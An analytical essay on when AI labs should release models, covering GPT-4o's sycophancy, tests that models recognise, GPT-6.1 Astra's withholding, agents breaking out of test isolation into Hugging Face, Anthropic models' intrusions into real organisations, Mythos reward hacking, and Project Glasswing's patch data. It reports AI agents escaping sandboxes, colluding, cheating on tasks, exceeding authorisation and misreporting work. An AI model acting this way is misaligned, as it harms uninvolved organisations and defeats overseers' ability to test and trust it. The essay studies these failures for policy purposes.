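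Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it without being told seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model said this one felt slightly off, though they were thinking more of its tone and style than of flattery. No test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the good test results and released the update despite the concerns of a few staff.

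The trial users' approval was part of the problem, because asking people which version they prefer will not reveal a fault that they like. OpenAI had started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks that this change and several others, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains more generally that a model can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it, so that its answers look better without being better.

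OpenAI finished releasing the update to all users on Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if the update led one user in 100,000 into a serious mistake, it could have harmed up to 5,000 people.

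Wide use revealed within three days a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, but this is weaker evidence for early release than it seems. A few testers had sensed the fault, and OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before release, as it decided to do afterwards. A delay just long enough to write a test for sycophancy might have prevented the episode, although another month of the same tests would have achieved nothing.

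OpenAI also learned that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. No test of the model could have revealed this change in how people used it. The change was important because flattery matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they are writing a cover letter.

### Forecasting behaviour from old conversations

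One bad update can't show how often tests fail. OpenAI researchers looked for more systematic evidence in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Developers usually choose test prompts that are difficult or dangerous. Such prompts show how a model responds to hard cases, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that uses recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. Researchers removed the last reply from each conversation, had the unreleased model write a new one, and counted how often it did something wrong. After the release, they made the same count on the released model's conversations with users and compared the two. OpenAI already uses this method in its safety reviews, according to the paper.

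In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, counting only faults whose frequency changed markedly. The Decoder reported that the method also uncovered previously hidden misbehaviour. A developer can therefore learn much of what release would show about common faults without releasing the model.

The method still depends on earlier releases, because it replays conversations people had with them. A developer that released nothing for a year would be replaying conversations with a weaker model, and a much stronger one would probably attract new uses. The method also examines one reply at a time, so it can't show how people's interactions with a model change over time. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed its own failure to consider such changes in how people use ChatGPT. Replayed conversations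 can also miss rare faults, as a small group of testers can.

Release doesn't automatically fill these gaps, however, because a company learns from it only what it has decided to measure and what users complain about loudly enough. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) responds to the objection that companies already see how their products behave in use. It argues that clicks, return visits and completed tasks measure whether the product serves the company's goals, but not whether users can check the answers or who has to deal with the mistakes. The trial of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

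### When a model recognises a test

Tests also become less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) thought in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the company's assessment of the model's alignment might be less sensitive than the company believed. METR had also seen some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

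In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI tried to find out when a model's ability to recognize a test makes the result unreliable. It compared its tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked the model whether each session had been a test. If the task itself leads the model to classify a session as a test, the test is still fair, because the model will do the same when a real user sets that task. But the result may not carry over to real use if the model recognizes the test from its artificial surroundings.

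People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. But it can also behave worse, if it treats a simulation as a place where nothing matters. Suppose a model takes its situation to be a test with probability *q*. It misbehaves with probability *s* when it does so, and with probability *r* when it takes the situation to be real. Then

rate of misbehaviour = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

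Suppose that *q* is 90 per cent in tests and 5 per cent in ordinary use.

| Model | *s* | *r* | Rate in tests | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well when it suspects a test | 0% | 10% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Behaves badly when it suspects a test | 30% | 0% | 27% | 1.5% |

The developer would release the first model and withhold the second, even though the first is more dangerous in ordinary use. Watching real use would correct this mistake, and so would more realistic tests, because the two rates get closer as *q* in tests approaches *q* in use.

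### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests found a serious fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, and on 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done.

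Jain described a trade-off in making models more persistent. A good assistant should keep working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. But a model that tries harder to finish a task may also be more likely to do things nobody has authorized. If it then gives a misleading account of its work, the user may never find out.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from several researchers, who welcomed the decision but drew different lessons from it.

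- Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, because such decisions should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the cause, so OpenAI should show that any improvement holds beyond those tests.
- Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that slowing AI down was not the point, and asked for clear rules led by governments.
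- Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His research has found that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how a group of them will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome.

Baronchelli recommended slowing deployment while research continues. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this if the research includes using the withheld model to build stronger ones. Baronchelli also pointed out that the published information does not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed the standard or failed badly.

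The case shows that tests can catch a subtle fault in behaviour. But OpenAI had spent the two months before the announcement studying models that ignored the limits of their tasks, so it knew what to look for. It had learned this from an attack by a model it never intended to release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The internal research model mainly responsible for the July attack was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well this model and others could hack, partly to decide what safeguards such models need. Many agents (copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves) ran at the same time. OpenAI had meant to keep them separate and offline, but they found ways to contact each other and reach the internet.

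While looking for solutions to their test questions, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these. Most agents had already found the answer by cheating, but many carried on because they had read online that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

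OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and later that month one of its teams saw such messages and unauthorised internet access. In early July, after the agents caused a breakdown, a security team repaired the damage and testing resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company considered the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security.

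Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), and the behaviour had begun two months earlier.

### Anthropic's intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Within two days, it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the first in April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests.

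One organisation lost several hundred rows of data from a working database. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It then used what it found there to get further into that company's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. AISI separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

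In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It revised this view in September after a longer investigation, concluding that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

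Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models did this only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. They therefore resemble the second model in the table above, and Anthropic was unsure how worried to be. But such a model can still be dangerous. In the real incidents, a mistaken instruction made a real network look like a test, so *q* was high even though the model's actions could do real harm.

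Anthropic had also missed a weak warning sign while training Mythos 5. It made two versions and trained only one on a set of exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more useful, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers this a mistake. As with GPT-4o, a clear preference among the people who tried the model outweighed weak evidence of a problem.

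### How long each fault went unrecognised

| Fault | First appeared | Developer understood it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised contact and break-ins | 12 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| Intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

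These figures are weaker evidence for release than they seem, because the delays inside the companies came mostly from poor monitoring. The public exposed a fault in days, while faults inside the companies went unrecognised for months. But any user could see flattery on the screen, whereas the intrusions were in the records of thousands of test runs that nobody was reading closely.

Releasing these models earlier would not have prevented the intrusions either. A developer has to test a model before releasing it, often without safeguards, and the intrusions happened during tests of that kind.

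They do show that a model can do harm without being released to the public. None of the organisations had agreed to take part in a test, and Hugging Face would have been no safer if OpenAI had promised never to release the model.

A model can be more dangerous in the laboratory than after release in one respect, because it may run there without safeguards. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce its models' tendency to break into computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the misuse filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. These findings don't show that release is safe, since far more people who want to misuse a model can reach it once it is public. But a company that withholds a model for safety and then runs it without safeguards protects the public from only some of the danger.

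### The pauses and what changed

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model most responsible and paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI says a significant number of projects that used Astra or its hacking models then stayed on hold until they met the company's new security standard. The company separated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from each other. It also began to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or testing. When a severe alert arrives, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

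Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its search. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It built a system that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check before each test that the internet is cut off, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model what it may not do. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, though some of the riskiest was still on hold, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

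Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, months before it discovered the intrusions. The work covered Anthropic's own systems and its staff's use of AI agents, but the company largely overlooked tests, especially those run by other companies.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Events soon gave his concern some support. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again exceeded their instructions, this time by visiting American government websites without authorisation. The agents had read only public information, but Beaumont reported that the company paused training of its most advanced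 models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

### Which faults appear where

The cases suggest a rough division.

| Kind of fault | Example | Where it appeared | What withholding the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users enjoy behaviour that harms them | GPT-4o's flattery | Wide use, after a few testers had doubts | Helps only if the developer writes a new test |
| The model exceeds its authority or misreports its work | GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests before release | Protects the public while the developer works on a repair |
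| The model learns to cheat | Mythos Preview | Training | Nothing, if the developer repairs it during training |
| Agents break out or cooperate without permission | Hugging Face | Internal testing | Nothing for the victims |

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was cheating by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and started again from an earlier version. This caused little disruption because nobody was using the model yet.

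Few of the faults in these cases clearly required public release to find. Release is most likely to be needed to reveal changes in what people use a model for, effects that build up over many conversations, and faults so rare that only millions of users will meet them. A developer can test for faults that arise only in large groups of agents without releasing the model, by running a thousand copies in its own laboratory.

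Experience with one fault makes the next one easier to find. OpenAI introduced tests for flattery after the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic now tests its models on impossible tasks. But someone still has to encounter each new kind of fault first. A fault that first appears in public may harm many people, but they will also complain. The harm may be smaller if the fault appears inside a company, provided that someone is watching. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It already had monitors of this kind when the tests began but was not running them on those tests.

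## Whether defenders use the time a delay buys

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers could get a similar model. It has since published running totals of the flaws found and fixed, so Mythos is the best available case for checking what defenders do with a head start.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model from 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic limited outside access to partners doing defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its safety policy did not require this limit. The company thought the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon would stay low even after a general release, although it was very unsure. It expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models before long.

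Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, on 9 June, but it was available for only three days. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, someone posted a technique on X that allegedly got round the safeguards, and on 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born staff, and the company switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic said its review found that the technique produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the order may have delayed internal use as well, though not development. The Fable models later became available again, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

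Defenders had only part of the fifteen weeks between internal use and public release. The partners had the last nine, and about 150 more organisations had a week at most, because they were due to join after Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the next stage on 2 June.

Anthropic also needed the time to develop its own safeguards. On 2 June it said it had not yet developed any strong enough for a general release, and a week later it released Fable 5. Amodei said in October that the company had waited until stronger safeguards were in place, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but Anthropic has not publicly explained what changed in that week.

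### Many flaws found, few repaired

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos preview*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that around 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical) by 22 May. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

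These companies can repair their own code, but open-source software often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model listed 23,019 possible flaws. For most of these, someone had to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it was and write a report before a maintainer could start on a fix. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

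Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's totals for 22 May, the closest to the June release. Anthropic (2026) gave new totals for 2 November on the same dashboard, and these include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Date in 2026 | Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
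| 22 May, all flaws | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November, all flaws | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some fixes appear without an announcement, so Anthropic had probably missed a few. And the maintainers were overloaded.

The November figures suggest that overload was the main problem. By then the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those early reports, maintainers had fixed fewer than 40 per cent of them. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. The number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported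 no more flaws.

Companies worked much faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. How quickly flaws were fixed seems to have depended more on who was responsible for the code than on which model had found them.

### What outsiders could check

Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic. Outside security firms confirmed that more than 90 per cent of the open-source findings they reviewed were real, but Anthropic had engaged the firms. Anthropic also keeps most details secret until fixes are widely installed. This protects users but prevents anyone else from checking the partners' 10,000 flaws.

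The best independent checks come from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Around the time of Fable 5's release, VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws in the public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside its dashboard. When Garrity (2026) looked again nearly five months into the project, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421 on the dashboard. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping.

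He also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude called 91.5 per cent of them serious, while the maintainers called 51.3 per cent serious. Headline counts of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings are therefore probably too high. In 18 cases someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, which means other people were finding the same flaws. Some of those people may be attackers, who could exploit a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

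The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing on 8 June that almost nothing had been fixed and that he found something fishy about the data. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests do not settle that dispute, because they measured whether a model could carry out a long attack. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* pointed out that the tests also took place on simulated networks without active defences.

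### Who was left out

The first group of partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic added more of them in the June expansion, when the head start was almost over. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced security tools. By then it had accepted about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of that number.

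Exclusion matters less if the partners' repairs reach everyone else. Anyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes without using Mythos. But a small hospital may run software that no partner maintains, and it may take months to install updates. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

Each fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose that every two weeks, half of the remaining users install the fix. If attackers need four days to build an attack from the fix, 82 per cent of users are still exposed when the attacks begin, compared with 25 per cent if half install it every two days. A head start spent only on finding flaws can therefore leave slow organisations worse off for a while.

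### Attacks before and after June

Attackers did not need Mythos to do serious damage. TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat* described how someone used GPT-4.1 and Claude Code to help break into at least nine Mexican government organisations between November 2025 and February 2026. The models' safeguards slowed the attacker but did not stop the campaign. While Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet) that it believed had been developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* said the company may have prevented a wide-scale attack by discovering the exploit first.

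There was no obvious surge in attacks in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 flaws found with AI and confirmed attacks on 14, about the same share as for flaws in general. Only one of those 14 flaws came from Project Glasswing. Attackers began exploiting about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. But the median time before VulnCheck added a flaw to its list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that most attackers who used AI in this period added it to familiar methods.

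Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Also in August, attackers hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in the print software PaperCut, four days after the flaws became public. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reported that the attackers had probably used AI to build the attack.

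In October, maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of websites, announced two severe flaws. Several researchers, all using AI, had independently worked out how to exploit them. A team led by an OpenAI initiative wrote the fixes, but Cloudflare then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*. That month, Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies.

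None of this proves that the delay failed, since it had ended by then. But severe flaws in some of the world's most widely used software remained when the delay ended. Google also discovered a criminal's server running a system that read new patches, wrote attacks and launched them without human help. The system could use several advanced models as well as models running on local machines, so withholding any single model would probably have made little difference to it.

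Preventing attacks is the clearest benefit of the delay, though it leaves the least evidence. Mozilla repaired the flaws, so attackers can no longer use them against an up-to-date copy of Firefox, but nobody can say how many attackers would have found them.

### Two verdicts on Mythos

Mowshowitz defended the delay with a wave of damaging attacks in mind. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively favoured releasing Mythos soon after training, but it considered whether the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe. These positions partly address different questions, so a person could believe both that the delay prevented billions of dollars in damage and that the model was never a threat to civilisation.

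To decide which policy was better overall, each side would have to show something about three groups.

| Group | If the delay was right | If an early release was right |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A public Mythos would have let them do much more than other models did | Safeguards, or the models they already had, would have kept the difference small |
| Defenders | Partners fixed important flaws that attackers would otherwise have used | Many more defenders would have fixed many more flaws |
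| Everyone else | Waiting cost them little | Earlier experience would have prepared them better |

The closest comparison for how attackers would have responded to an early release of Mythos is GPT-5.5. OpenAI released it with safeguards in April, and it matched the first version of Mythos in one simulated attack. VulnCheck's figures show no surge in attacks over the next two months, which slightly favours an early release. But attacks are often discovered long after the flaws they exploit, so models released in the spring may have caused the rise in August. Releasing Mythos early would also have been riskier than releasing GPT-5.5 if Anthropic was right that nobody had strong enough safeguards for it.

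Whether earlier access would have helped defenders depends on who maintains the code. The Claude Security figures suggest that companies that repair their own software would probably have fixed more. Open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and thousands of new Mythos users would have sent them still more, often about the same flaws. Garrity nevertheless concluded that giving defenders better models was, for now, more likely to help them than attackers, but his data end in June, before the worst months.

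The case for delay is weaker for open-source software than Anthropic hoped, because so few fixes arrived in time. It is stronger for the big partners if Mozilla is typical of them, but nobody has published enough to tell whether it is.

More data about the same case would not be enough to choose between the verdicts. Suppose there were 500 serious AI-assisted attacks between June and December. The delay prevented 300 attacks if an early release would have led to 800, but it caused 100 if wider access would have helped defenders enough to keep the total to 400. We could observe only the 500, because Anthropic could not both release the model in February and withhold it until June.

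Researchers could compare the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned with similar ones that it did not. If attackers later broke into the scanned projects less often, the scanning worked. But this would not show that withholding Mythos worked, since Anthropic could have scanned the same projects and also released the model. To test withholding, researchers would need to compare several models with similar abilities, some released immediately and others withheld. Even that comparison would be difficult, because each release would affect attackers and defenders everywhere.

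### Whether other institutions adapted

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the harm that a given AI ability does at a given level of spread. In their 2024 framework, people can make harmful uses less likely (avoidance), limit the damage they do (defence), or repair it afterwards (remedy). For hacking, police might arrest people who sell attack tools, a water company might disconnect its pumps from the internet, and a hospital might practise working without its computers.

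The framework separates all of this from controls on who can get a model. The White House's order of 12 June was one of these controls. It could gain time, but it did not repair any software or prepare anyone for an attack.

Important institutions noticed Mythos without being able to use it. After the April announcement, finance ministers discussed the model at the International Monetary Fund, the governor of the Bank of England said people had to take it very seriously, and the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders. These discussions and warnings make people safer only if someone acts on them.

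Some defenders did act. The American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive that calls for fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, while many organisations take weeks. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. In October the National Security Agency urged website owners to install the PHP fixes at once or take their sites offline, and many sites, including government ones, went offline for a time.

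Other defenders were slower to act. The FBI issued its alert on 13 November, although attackers had been using an AI hacking tool called ARTEX since at least August. The White House's task force on superintelligence first met in October, six months after the Mythos announcement, and commissioned a report. Most of the reported measures were defences, and far fewer were remedies, such as plans to keep essential services running after an attack. Remedies would help whichever model the attacker used.

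The delay helped institutions even less when their problems were unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's warning gave a school or an employer no particular reason to prepare for a model that was also much better at research and office work. Those institutions could not start learning from Fable 5 until June, and they lost access to it after three days.

### Why software is easier to repair than people are to protect

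A software company can write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. At two weeks per serious flaw, even a single maintainer could have fixed four in the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. Once users have installed a fix, even a stronger model cannot exploit that flaw.

Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer than updating software, because researchers have to design a vaccine, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and then get it to people one at a time. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast. A nine-week head start would cover less than a fifth of that time. Some defences are quicker to put in place, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they make an attack harder without protecting anyone who is exposed.

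A short delay can remove some dangers in cybersecurity, while in biology it mostly postpones them. Postponing a pandemic is still very valuable, and defenders can use the extra time to prepare. But if a developer withholds a model for a few months because of its biological abilities, releasing it afterward will usually be nearly as dangerous, unless the developer blocks those abilities in the public version.

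Refusals hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, but they still have drawbacks. Constantin reported that Amodei said Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers. Amodei also said the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

Software is not always easier to protect than people. A software fix can show attackers which flaw to attack, whereas a vaccine does not teach anyone to make the disease. Some computer systems are also almost as hard to update as people are to vaccinate. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working attacks on a type of refrigeration system found in French supermarkets, in 28 minutes and for about $6. If the owner of such equipment cannot update it easily, a few months' warning may achieve very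 little.

Altman has suggested that AI may also find flaws in hardware. He no longer expects people to be able to fix every bug, and thinks they will have to completely change how they defend computers. A company can fix a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but it may need years to replace a faulty chip in every machine that contains one.
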